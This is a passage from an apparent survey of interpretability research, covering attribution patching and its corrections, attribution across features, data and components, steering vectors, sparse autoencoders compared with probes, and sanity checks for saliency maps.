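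In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about interpretability research on language models as a whole. They write that most studies use ad-hoc evaluations and share no theoretical foundations, which makes it hard to compare techniques or measure progress. As a remedy, they return to the oldest of the four vocabularies and classify research by the kind of mediator it uses and how researchers search for the mediators that matter. Under this scheme, a study has to specify its causal units before it describes a mechanism. The team includes Belinkov and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, so in this paper at least, NLP and mechanistic researchers settled on one vocabulary.

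### A fast approximation and its older relative

Activation patching is slow because every component needs its own run. Nanda's *attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. He developed it while at Anthropic and presented it as a way to find promising components that researchers could then check with exact patches.

The derivation takes one step of calculus. Let f(a) be the model's score in the corrupted run, considered as a function of a single activation a, with everything else about the input held fixed. The true effect of a patch is f(a_clean) − f(a_corrupted). Near any point, a smooth function looks like a straight line whose slope is its gradient, so

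f(a_clean) − f(a_corrupted) ≈ gradient at a_corrupted × (a_clean − a_corrupted)

If the activation is a list of numbers, the researcher does this for each entry and adds up the results. The method needs a clean run, a corrupted run and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all activations at once. Nanda estimated that in the largest GPT-2, covering every attention head at every position in a prompt of 100 word pieces would be about 30,000 times faster with this method than with exact patching.

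The gradient estimate is less accurate when the function curves. If f(a) = a² and the patch moves a from 1 to 3, the gradient 2a is 2 at the starting point and the change in a is 2, so the estimate is 4. The true effect is 3² − 1² = 8. The estimate misses half of it because it follows a straight line while the curve gets steeper. In practice, Nanda found the approximation decent for small changes, such as the output of one head, and poor for large ones.

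Attribution patching would have looked familiar to anyone who had worked on saliency maps, because it has the same form as *gradient × input*, a method from 2017. Gradient × input scores an input feature by multiplying its value by the gradient at that value. The value is also the feature's change from zero, so both methods multiply a gradient by a change. Unlike attribution patching, gradient × input scores inputs instead of internal activations, compares them with zero instead of a second prompt, and takes the gradient at the actual input instead of the corrupted one. Nanda also describes a variant for attention weights that needs no second prompt and multiplies each weight by its gradient, which is gradient × input applied inside the model.

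This was not quite a reinvention. His related-work section does not mention gradient × input, but it discusses gradient-based attribution and names a favourite, *integrated gradients*, which he says transfers easily from inputs to internals. He had found nobody using such methods to approximate patching. That link was a real gain because it gives the score a meaning that researchers can test, by running the exact patch and seeing how far off the estimate was. Soon afterwards, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, applied the approximation to the connections between components and reported better results than all existing methods for finding circuits automatically.

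There is a better case that the older field had already met attribution patching's problems. Integrated gradients, also from 2017, averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. In the example above, the gradient rises steadily from 2 to 6, so its average is 4, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives exactly 8. Researchers on saliency maps had also worried about *saturation*, where a feature matters a lot but the gradient is almost zero at the point where they measure it. Gradient × input was partly a response to this, according to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025). *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified saturated attention as one of two main reasons why attribution patching misses important components. The other was cancellation, where positive and negative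 effects add up to almost nothing. The paper proposed fixes for both.

### Eight methods as one approximation

Input attribution also had confusing terminology. Its methods came from game theory, function approximation and attempts to produce cleaner pictures, and they had no common goal. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), Tessa Han and colleagues proved that eight popular methods all fit a simple linear model to the black box in some neighbourhood of the input and report the linear model's coefficients. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and the measure of error they use.

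LIME, for instance, switches features on and off, gives more weight to versions close to the original input, and minimises the squared error between the outputs of the simple model and the model being explained. Occlusion covers one part of an image at a time, so its neighbourhood consists of inputs with one feature missing. The gradient methods match the two models' slopes instead of their outputs. The plain gradient adds random noise that shrinks towards zero, and SmoothGrad adds the same kind of noise without shrinking it. C-LIME uses the same neighbourhood as SmoothGrad and differs only in how it measures error. Integrated gradients scales the input by every factor from 0 to 1, whereas gradient × input uses only factors just below 1.

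For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the plain gradient is 6, the slope at that point. Gradient × input gives 18, which is how much f would change between 0 and 3 if the slope were 6 throughout. Integrated gradients gives 9, the actual change over that interval. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem showing that no method can be the most accurate in every neighbourhood. Explanations that disagree may therefore be answers to different questions, and practitioners should choose a method based on the neighbourhood they care about.

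This unifies the methods more strongly than a shared label would, because a result about the general framework applies to all eight. But the framework covers only attribution to inputs.

### Inputs, training data and model components

Han also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which extends the comparison to three kinds of attribution. For the refused loan, *feature attribution* would show how much the applicant's debt ratio counted, *data attribution* would show which past applications in the training data pushed the network towards refusal, and *component attribution* would show which neurons or layers produced the refusal. Feature attribution comes from explainable AI, component attribution from mechanistic interpretability, and data attribution from *data-centric AI*, whose researchers try to improve models by improving their data. Zhang and colleagues argue that all three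 use the same few techniques and differ mainly in what they apply them to.

The table follows theirs, with one or two examples of each method.

| Technique | Input features | Training data | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct perturbation | Occlusion | Leave-one-out | Causal tracing |
| Shapley value | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Other values from game theory | Core value, Myerson value | Data Banzhaf | – |
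| Learned mask | L2X | – | Subnetwork pruning |
| First-order gradient | Gradient × input | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Second-order gradient | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | – |
| Gradients along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

In the first row, a researcher covers part of an image, retrains the model without one training example, or replaces one activation, then sees how the output changes. Changing one thing at a time can miss effects that depend on several things together, so the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, averages what each feature, example or neuron adds to every possible group of the others. A *learned mask* marks what to keep and what to drop, and training adjusts it until a small selection preserves the output. In the last row, researchers remove many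 different subsets and fit a linear model that predicts the output from what remains.

The methods in the gradient rows all use gradients, but they differ in more than the names of their variables. Feature attribution takes the gradient of the output with respect to the input. GradDot takes the dot product of two gradients with respect to the model's parameters, one for a training example and one for the test case. Influence functions also use second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient changes, to estimate without retraining how the model would differ if a training example were removed.

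The row about paths is the weakest. In integrated gradients, the path runs from a baseline to the input; in TracIn, it is the sequence of steps the model took during training; and in path patching, it is a connection between two components of the network. Zhang and colleagues admit that the definitions differ and call the shared idea high-level. Integrated gradients and TracIn are mathematically related, since both add up small changes to recover a total, but path patching seems to be in the row mainly because its name includes the word "path".

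Han's theorem covers eight feature attribution methods but does not yet extend to data attribution or component attribution. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that data attribution may approximate a model's weights as a function of its training examples, and that component attribution may approximate the model's predictions as a function of its parts.

### What the empty cells mean

Zhang and colleagues treat the gaps in their table as research opportunities. A technique that works in one column may be missing from another because nobody in the second community knew about it, in which case that community has missed a result. But the method may also require too many resources, serve no useful purpose, or have already been published under a heading the table does not use. The three gaps in the table have different explanations.

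Zhang and colleagues single out second-order methods for components, and this gap was real. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, filled it with a correction for attribution patching. If δ is the change in an activation, g the gradient and H the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives, their estimate is

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For f(a) = a², the second derivative is 2 and the change is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. Adding it to the first-order estimate of 4 gives the true effect, 8. A network's full Hessian would be enormous, but the formula needs only its product with δ, which takes one more backward pass. For large changes, the researcher can split the patch into several steps and apply the correction to each.

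They measured the error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, the error fell from 18.1% to 12.0% with one correction and to 3.0% with five steps. Attribution patching had ranked one attention head 27th when its true rank was 7th, and the correction moved it to 12th. On the same task in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps cut the error from 19.8% to 3.5%.

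The correction does not always help. On the small model Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, and five steps reduced it only to 18.0%. On factual recall in Llama, the error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%. Adding a second-order term cannot make a straight-line estimate accurate if the higher-order terms are also large.

Zhang and Wang knew the work in the other two columns and cite integrated Hessians and influence functions as evidence that curvature is informative and practical to compute. But they could not use integrated Hessians unchanged, because it measures interactions between features and its formula gives the second-order term a weight of ¼ instead of ½. In the a² example, it would add 2 instead of the required 4. The shortcut of using only the curvature at the patched neuron did even worse, with errors above 750%, because most of the curvature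 comes from the rest of the network.

The gap also did less harm than it appears from the table, because integrated gradients already worked about as well in most tests on smaller models. Zhang and Wang compared their method with integrated gradients applied to each head on nine tasks, using equal computation, and found seven ties and two wins for their own. The main advantage is speed on large models, where they estimate that each task would take about 25 days on one graphics processor with integrated gradients and between 2.4 and 28.7 hours with the single-step correction. With Minxing Zheng, they have since tried another approach, which does not draw on work in the table's other columns. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), they patch a few components exactly and use the errors to correct the remaining estimates. In GPT-2, four components accounted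 for 80% of the error.

The gap for learned masks over training data looks different because the computation required could alone explain why few people tried them. Testing a mask on an image takes one run of the model, whereas testing a mask on a training set can mean training a new model. The cell also may not be empty. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 method called DVRL, which learns how likely each training example should be to take part in training and adjusts those probabilities according to the model's performance on a validation set. This is close to their own description of a learned mask, but they list DVRL under "other techniques" because it uses reinforcement learning. The gap therefore comes at least partly from how they sorted the methods.

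The third gap, applying other values from game theory to components, is the hardest to judge. Zhang and colleagues write that many such values have been used only for features, although their table lists Data Banzhaf under training data. The Banzhaf value appealed to data researchers because its rankings stay stable when measurements are noisy, as they are when a model is retrained. Running a fixed model twice on the same input is much less noisy, so there is less reason to use the Banzhaf value for components. The Myerson value, which lets only connected players cooperate, seems better suited to a circuit. Any such method would still have to outperform Neuron Shapley or plain patching by enough to justify the extra computation.

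Zhang and colleagues discuss the objection that the three kinds of attribution have benefited from developing separately and will continue to, because each has natural comparisons within its own field. Feature attribution can be compared with models that are interpretable from the start, data attribution with other ways to choose a small representative training set, and component attribution with pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. Zhang and colleagues reply that this does not rule out unification, but concede that their three techniques leave out some methods, including sparse autoencoders, which find new components instead of scoring existing ones.

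Zhang and Wang's experiments give the opposing view some support, even within a single column. Zhang and Wang used GIM, a gradient method designed to find the important connections between components, to score individual heads. It did worse than uncorrected attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They do not count this against GIM, because it was built for another purpose. But if a method can become less useful when applied to heads instead of connections, then a shared technique is weak evidence that a method will work in another column.

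### Methods that cross the columns

Several recent methods combine kinds of attribution. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines feature attribution with data attribution to find which parts of which training images were most responsible for a decision. A saliency map can highlight the stripes on a zebra, but it doesn't show whether the model learned about stripes from zebras. Data attribution can identify an influential training image, but not which part of it mattered. The paper reports that researchers had studied each approach extensively but had done comparatively little work on combining them.

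*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) connects training data with components by using influence functions to trace interpretable units inside a language model back to the examples that formed them. It then intervenes on the training data to test whether those examples affect how a circuit develops. Earlier studies had mostly observed that certain data patterns and attention heads appeared together. Tracing a component to its training examples requires both data attribution and component attribution, which is a stronger argument for unifying them than an empty cell in a table of methods.

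Patching methods have also borrowed rules from feature attribution. RelP, a 2025 method that Nanda co-developed, replaces the gradients in attribution patching with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. Explainable-AI researchers introduced that technique in 2015 to trace an image classifier's output back to pixels. According to Zhang and Wang, RelP makes the recovered circuits more faithful to the model. The two methods are ten years apart, but attribution patching did not exist for most of that time.

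Other transfers have needed little adaptation. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) gives a way to check someone else's data-attribution scores without repeating the whole computation, and notes that the same procedure works for model components. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates how much each passage in a prompt affected a language model's answer, using a refined version of Gunn's algorithm for training data. Gunn's algorithm was also published in 2026, so the idea moved from training data to prompts within a year. The context-attribution paper still reviews context attribution, training-data attribution and feature attribution under three separate headings.

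## Reading concepts from a model's activations

An attribution score measures how much a layer or neuron contributed to an output, but not what information it carried. Researchers have mostly relied on two ideas to find that information. One is that a model represents a concept, such as politeness, as a direction in its activations. The other is that each set of activations is a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, which an algorithm can learn without labelled examples. NLP researchers had applied both ideas to word vectors by 2015, and both reappeared under new names when researchers began to study large language models.

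### A concept as a direction

A *word vector* is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents a word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, who developed the word2vec method for producing these vectors, showed that adding and subtracting them often gives sensible results. If you subtract "man" from "king" and add "woman", the closest word apart from those three is "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" works as a rough direction for gender.

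From about 2016, NLP researchers used probes, under various names, on networks that process whole sentences. Yossi Adi and colleagues used the term "auxiliary prediction task", and Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues used "diagnostic classifier". To test if a layer's activations show whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, a researcher saves those activations for many sentences and trains a probe to predict the answer from them. If the probe does well on new sentences, the layer contains the information, though the model may not use it. A flexible probe can also learn the task by itself, so later studies added control tasks.

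In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced *concept activation vectors*, a version of probing for computer vision. They trained a linear classifier to separate a network's activations for pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations for random pictures, and took the direction that leads most directly from the random group to the stripes group. They then used gradients to test whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra", and reported the share of zebra pictures for which it would. This linked the concept to the network's output, which most probes did not do.

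In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues published a method for finding *steering vectors* in language models. They used optimisation to find a vector that made the model write a chosen sentence when they added it to the activations. They could also do arithmetic with these vectors, changing a sentence's sentiment by adding the difference between the vectors for positive and negative examples. A year later Alexander Turner and colleagues published *activation addition*, which needs no optimisation. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other and added the result to the activations in a later run. Also in 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the name *representation engineering* for a broader programme of reading and changing concepts such as honesty. Belinkov's complaint was about their paper.

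### Reading a direction and adding it

The simplest version of the calculation uses averages. Suppose a layer has only two activations. Two polite requests produce the values (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two rude ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The polite average is (5, 6), the rude average is (2, 2) and the difference is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by this length gives the direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

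To read the politeness of a new request with activations x = (4, 3), she multiplies the matching entries and adds the results:

x · d = 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8

The polite average scores 7.8 on this scale and the rude average 2.8, so the halfway point is 5.3 and the new request counts as slightly rude. To steer the model, she adds some of the direction to the activations while the model is running:

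x + 2d = (4 + 1.2, 3 + 1.6) = (5.2, 4.6)

The score rises to 6.8, and the later layers continue from the changed activations as if the request had been more polite.

The methods differ mainly in how they choose d. Activation addition subtracts one example's activations from another's, a linear probe finds the boundary that best separates the two groups, and Zou and colleagues looked for the main pattern in many such differences. These choices can give different directions for the same examples. All the methods also pick up incidental differences in the data. If the polite requests happen to be longer, d will partly measure length, and adding it may produce long-winded answers.

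A direction that is good for reading a concept may be poor for steering the model, because a probe can rely on a correlation that plays no part in the model's later computation, while steering works only if later layers respond to the change. NLP researchers had already combined reading and steering before anyone wrote of steering vectors. At BlackboxNLP in 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used diagnostic classifiers to find where a recurrent network stopped correctly representing whether a subject was singular or plural, then adjusted its activations to correct the mistake.

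Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors back to word-vector arithmetic and argue that old criticisms, including a lack of causal evidence, also apply to the newer linear probes. There is a fairly strong case that the basic method duplicates earlier work, since the 2018 experiment already read a direction and changed it. But changing the tone of a large language model's freely generated text with one subtraction was a new use, and it required models that could write fluently.

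### Finding concepts without labels

Probes can only find what a researcher thinks to look for. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) listed this among the main weaknesses of probing and turned to *sparse coding*, also called dictionary learning, which needs no labels. The method goes back to work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field in the 1990s on how the brain's visual cortex represents images. Olshausen also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

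The method tries to rebuild each vector x from a dictionary of directions d₁ to dₘ, using amounts f₁ to fₘ that are mostly zero:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the *L1 penalty*, grows with the total amount used, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Training adjusts the dictionary and the amounts to make the loss small across the dataset. The dictionary is *overcomplete* if it has more directions than x has numbers.

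Take x = (3, 4), λ = 1 and a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first direction plus four of the second rebuild x exactly, with a loss of 7. Five units of the third direction also rebuild x exactly, with a loss of 5, so the penalty favours using the third direction alone. The penalty also makes the estimate slightly too small. Using 4.5 units gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5, for a loss of 4.75, so the method returns 4.5 units when the true amount is 5.

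*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) used this loss, with an extra term to limit the size of the dictionary's entries. The method turned 300-number word vectors into lists of 3,000 numbers, 91% of them zero. To test whether the new numbers were meaningful, the researchers showed three judges sets of five words, such as "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", in which all but one scored highly on the same number, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The judges were right 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones, where guessing would give 20%. Using the sparse vectors as inputs to other programs also raised the average score on seven language tasks from 71.0 to 75.2.

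Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, applied this idea to separating the senses of a word, such as "tie" meaning a piece of clothing or a drawn match. They proved that, under a simplified model of how people produce text, the vector for "tie" is approximately an average of the vectors its senses would have, weighted by each sense's share of the word's uses. They then used sparse coding to recover approximate senses from about 2,000 directions shared across words, which they called "atoms of discourse". They capped the number of atoms per word instead of using an L1 penalty.

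Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) moved to autoencoders in *SPINE*. Classic sparse coding solves a small optimisation problem for every vector to find its amounts, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* learns a layer, the encoder, that computes them in a single step. A second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the amounts. SPINE had 1,000 hidden units and was trained on vectors for 15,000 words. In the odd-word-out test, people were right 68% of the time with SPINE's vectors, compared with 23% for the original vectors and 28% for Faruqui's method.

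Faruqui's method had scored 71% in its own paper. Both papers call their test "word intrusion", but Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 numbers that varied most in each set of vectors, whereas Subramanian and colleagues sampled 300 at random and used crowdworkers as judges. These choices probably explain much of the difference in scores, and they make the two papers' scores impossible to compare.

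Subramanian and colleagues ended by saying they were looking into sparsity in the hidden layers of more sophisticated networks. Yun and colleagues did something similar with BERT, using classic sparse coding and a single dictionary for all 12 layers. One of their "transformer factors" responded to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". In the first layers it did not distinguish this from "left" as the opposite of "right", but by layer 4 it nearly did. A classifier that used only this factor scored 96.5 on F1, an accuracy measure, against 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. The comparison favors the factor because the researchers had picked it for responding to that word. Another factor responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)", a pattern that few linguists would have thought to probe for.

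### What was new in 2023

Two teams brought sparse autoencoders to the mechanistic community within weeks of each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Both teams wanted to solve the problem that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as academic citations and Korean text. The suspected cause is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

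| Work | What the researchers decomposed | Their name for the parts | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | Word vectors | Basis vectors | Odd word out, language tasks |
| Arora and colleagues | Word vectors | Atoms of discourse | Separating word senses |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Word vectors | Dimensions | Odd word out, language tasks |
| Yun and colleagues | All layers of BERT | Transformer factors | Inspection, altered sentences |
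| Cunningham and colleagues | Activations in two small language models | Dictionary features | Automated descriptions, patching |
| Bricken and colleagues | Neurons of a one-layer language model | Features | Human and automated ratings, effects on output |

Both 2023 papers use a loss function that Faruqui and colleagues had already used, squared error plus an L1 penalty, and Bricken and colleagues write that the decomposition "is not new". The sparse autoencoder also predates the two papers, as does the practice of interpreting an item by looking at the text that activates it most.

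Bricken and colleagues worked at a new scale. They trained on 8 billion sets of activations, more than 500,000 times as many examples as SPINE had, and their largest dictionary had 131,072 features for 512 neurons. Larger dictionaries made finer distinctions. With 512 features, the autoencoder had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, it had three, and the researchers worked out that one of them responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

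Decomposing a transformer's activations was less novel, because Yun and colleagues had done it two years earlier. There is a small dispute about how close their work came to that of Bricken and colleagues. Yun's group describes its dictionary as typically overcomplete, while Bricken's group calls it undercomplete, perhaps because one dictionary had to serve 12 layers.

The causal tests went further than those in the earlier papers. Yun and colleagues had changed the input text and watched a factor respond, whereas Cunningham and colleagues intervened inside the model, using activation patching. In sentences where Alice gives a snack to Bob, they replaced feature values with those from a version that named Vanessa instead of Bob. They needed fewer features to move the model towards the new answer than they did with principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions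 in data. The dictionary was still incomplete. When they replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

### Whether the 2023 papers missed the earlier work

Bricken and colleagues extended older work. In their related-work section, they credit Faruqui, Arora, SPINE and Yun, and describe their own paper as part of a longer tradition.

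Cunningham and colleagues cite Yun's paper as a similar approach and trace sparse coding to neuroscience, but they cite none of the three word-vector papers. In the comments on their forum post, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, a reader asked whether they had searched the academic literature and listed seven papers on sparsity in neural networks. One of the authors replied that he had searched, mainly for sparse coding and ways to decompose activations, and had found little beyond Yun's paper. He had seen almost none of the seven, which he said suggested "a big hole in my knowledge". The full paper cites three of the seven.

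Terminology may have played a part here, because the word-vector papers use the terms "embeddings" and "representations", so a search for work on activations could miss them. But the team knew the term "sparse coding", which is in the title of their earlier report, *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*. Yun's introduction also cites both Faruqui and Arora, so the team could have found them there. They may not have followed up those references, or may have thought word vectors too remote from a language model's activations to mention.

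Researchers can cite an older paper without using its findings. Subramanian and colleagues had tried the L1 penalty and rejected it because their own penalties gave more coherent dimensions at the same reconstruction error. They also objected that the total L1 penalty is the same whether a dimension is zero for every word or the zeros are spread evenly across dimensions. Bricken and colleagues used L1 and found that many units stopped responding to any input during training, so they reset those units at intervals. L1 also tends to underestimate how strong a feature is, giving 4.5, for example, when the true value is 5. In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues addressed this problem in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separating the decision about which features are active from the estimate of how strong they are.

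SPINE would not have fully solved these problems, because its penalties pushed every value towards 0 or 1, which would discard information about how strongly each feature was active. The hard limit on the number of active items that Arora and colleagues had used for words was a better candidate. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI adopted such a limit for sparse autoencoders in 2024, and credited a method that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had published a decade earlier.

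### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working but found no satisfactory one. Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so researchers can't check an autoencoder's features against it. In 2025 several teams instead tested whether the features were useful for a practical task, and compared them with much simpler methods.

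Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder features as inputs to probes. If each feature already stands for a concept, a probe built on features should have an advantage when ordinary probes struggle. The team used 113 datasets and four difficult conditions: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Probes on the features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement. Sparse autoencoders also seemed promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but the team then got similar results with simple methods.

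In a post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team report that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. This discouraged them because they had wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform the baselines. They also warn that lower reconstruction error, which developers had been using to compare new designs, may be a poor guide to usefulness.

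*AxBench* (2025) covered steering as well as detection. Its team included Christopher Manning and Atticus Geiger from NLP interpretability. To produce examples of a concept, they had a language model answer an instruction twice, once normally and once with the concept included. They tested methods from both communities on two of Google's Gemma models. For detecting concepts, one of the best methods was the difference between two averages, as calculated in the politeness example. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning (training the model further). Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

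At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how well sparse autoencoders and linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts that differed from those used in training. The sparse autoencoders did worse than the probes, which also needed little compute. The team announced that it would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had named scaling them to larger models as one of its two main goals. The team also changed course because other applications had failed, including attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and because researchers had found that the autoencoders' dictionaries missed some concepts.

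These tests favour the older methods in one respect, because the researcher names the concept in advance and can collect examples of it. Sparse autoencoders were meant to find concepts that nobody has thought of, such as base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks. Samuel Marks and colleagues, for instance, used them in 2024 to find and remove bias in a classifier. But such successes were few and usually concerned a single example.

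### Results in 2026

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, had no true list of a real model's features to compare results against. They therefore generated artificial data from known features and checked how many the autoencoders found. In the ICML version of the paper, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be structured differently from the artificial data, but the result confirms that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well from the wrong features.

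Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call their paper, *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench. When they used supervision to select and label features, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. Some of the poor result in AxBench therefore came from choosing the wrong feature or describing it wrongly. But sparse autoencoders were attractive mainly because they needed no labels, and this version needs them, as probes always have. LoRA was also not the strongest baseline in AxBench, where prompting beat fine-tuning.

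As of 2026, the evidence favours linear probes for detecting a known concept and prompts for steering a model towards one. Sparse autoencoders remain reasonable for exploring what a model represents, provided that researchers check each finding by other means.

### Would earlier contact have helped?

Closer contact with NLP researchers could have led to the baselines earlier, but by less than two years, because Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2023 and AxBench appeared in January 2025.

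The best argument that it would have helped is that the older papers had already used the right kind of test. Faruqui and colleagues and the SPINE team fed their sparse vectors to ordinary classifiers and compared the results with those from the original vectors. The same experiment on a language model's activations would have been an early version of Kantamneni's. Cunningham and colleagues instead compared their features with neurons, random directions and other methods that use no labels, and mostly measured how easily a language model could describe them. Researchers who worked on probes had also learned by 2019, after much criticism, that a high score means little without a good baseline.

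Yet Bricken and colleagues knew the word-vector papers and did not repeat their tests. They were looking for the building blocks of a model, and a better classifier for known concepts would not have shown whether they had found any. Sparse vectors had usually beaten the originals in Faruqui's tests, and SPINE improved on GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, in six of seven tasks. A team that knew these results in 2023 might well have expected sparse autoencoders to win, and so felt less need to check. One possible reason for the later reversal is that Faruqui's method gave a classifier 3,000 numbers instead of 300, while a modern language model's activations already contain thousands.

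The mechanistic community also corrected itself. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both the Kantamneni paper and the Google DeepMind study, and those results came out within about two months of AxBench. Contact between the research communities would more likely have changed the order of the work, with a comparison that needed little compute on a small model in 2023, before several laboratories spent a year training larger dictionaries.

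## Checking explanations against random models and rival explanations

Comparing an explanation method with a simpler one shows whether it is worth using, but not whether its results depend on anything the model learned. To test this, researchers can destroy what the model learned, for instance by replacing its parameters with random numbers, and run the method again. If the explanation hardly changes, it probably had little to do with the model's training. Researchers in computer vision, NLP and mechanistic interpretability have all used versions of this check, under names such as "sanity check", "control" and "random baseline".

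### Scrambling an image classifier

By 2018 researchers had many kinds of saliency map and often judged them by how sensible they looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two stricter tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, working back from the output towards the input, and compared the saliency map with the original after each step. In the second, they randomly shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

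Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps stayed the same even after Adebayo and colleagues randomised all 17 blocks of Inception v3, a Google image classifier. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the results of GradCAM and guided backpropagation, also failed. The failing methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model. The outline of a bird seems a reasonable explanation for the answer "bird", so people who judged the maps by eye had not noticed the problem.

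Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results, and a small linear model shows why. Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness (0, 0, 9, 8), and the trained weights are (0.5, −0.2, 0.4, 0.3). Gradient × input gives (0, 0, 3.6, 2.4). With the random weights (−0.3, 0.6, −0.5, 0.2), it gives (0, 0, −4.5, 1.6). If the display shows only absolute values, both maps have two bright pixels on a black background, a pattern that comes from the image rather than the weights. If the display includes signs, the third pixel is positive in the first map and negative in the second.

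Adebayo and colleagues saw the same thing in real networks. When they kept the signs, the correlation between maps from the original and randomised networks fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but the maps remained similar when they dropped the signs. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that their method only seemed to fail because the analysis had ignored signs and included pixels that the method sets to zero by design. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that some of the results may come from the choice of task. If the object always fills the middle of the picture, for example, two very different models may both have good reason to rely on the same pixels.

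These replies help integrated gradients more than guided backpropagation. A method whose output doesn't change with the model's parameters can't help an engineer find a fault in them. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because a map can depend on the model and still misdescribe it. Even so, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the tested methods passed fully. Vision researchers still use the first test. For instance, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps from a new image classifier.

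### Control tasks for probes

Probes have an additional problem, because a flexible probe can learn much of its task by itself. NLP researchers first dealt with this by probing networks with random weights, as Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues did as early as 2017. In September 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman reported that probes could identify parts of speech almost as well from an untrained network as from a trained one. Probes did clearly better with the trained network only when they were given fewer examples.

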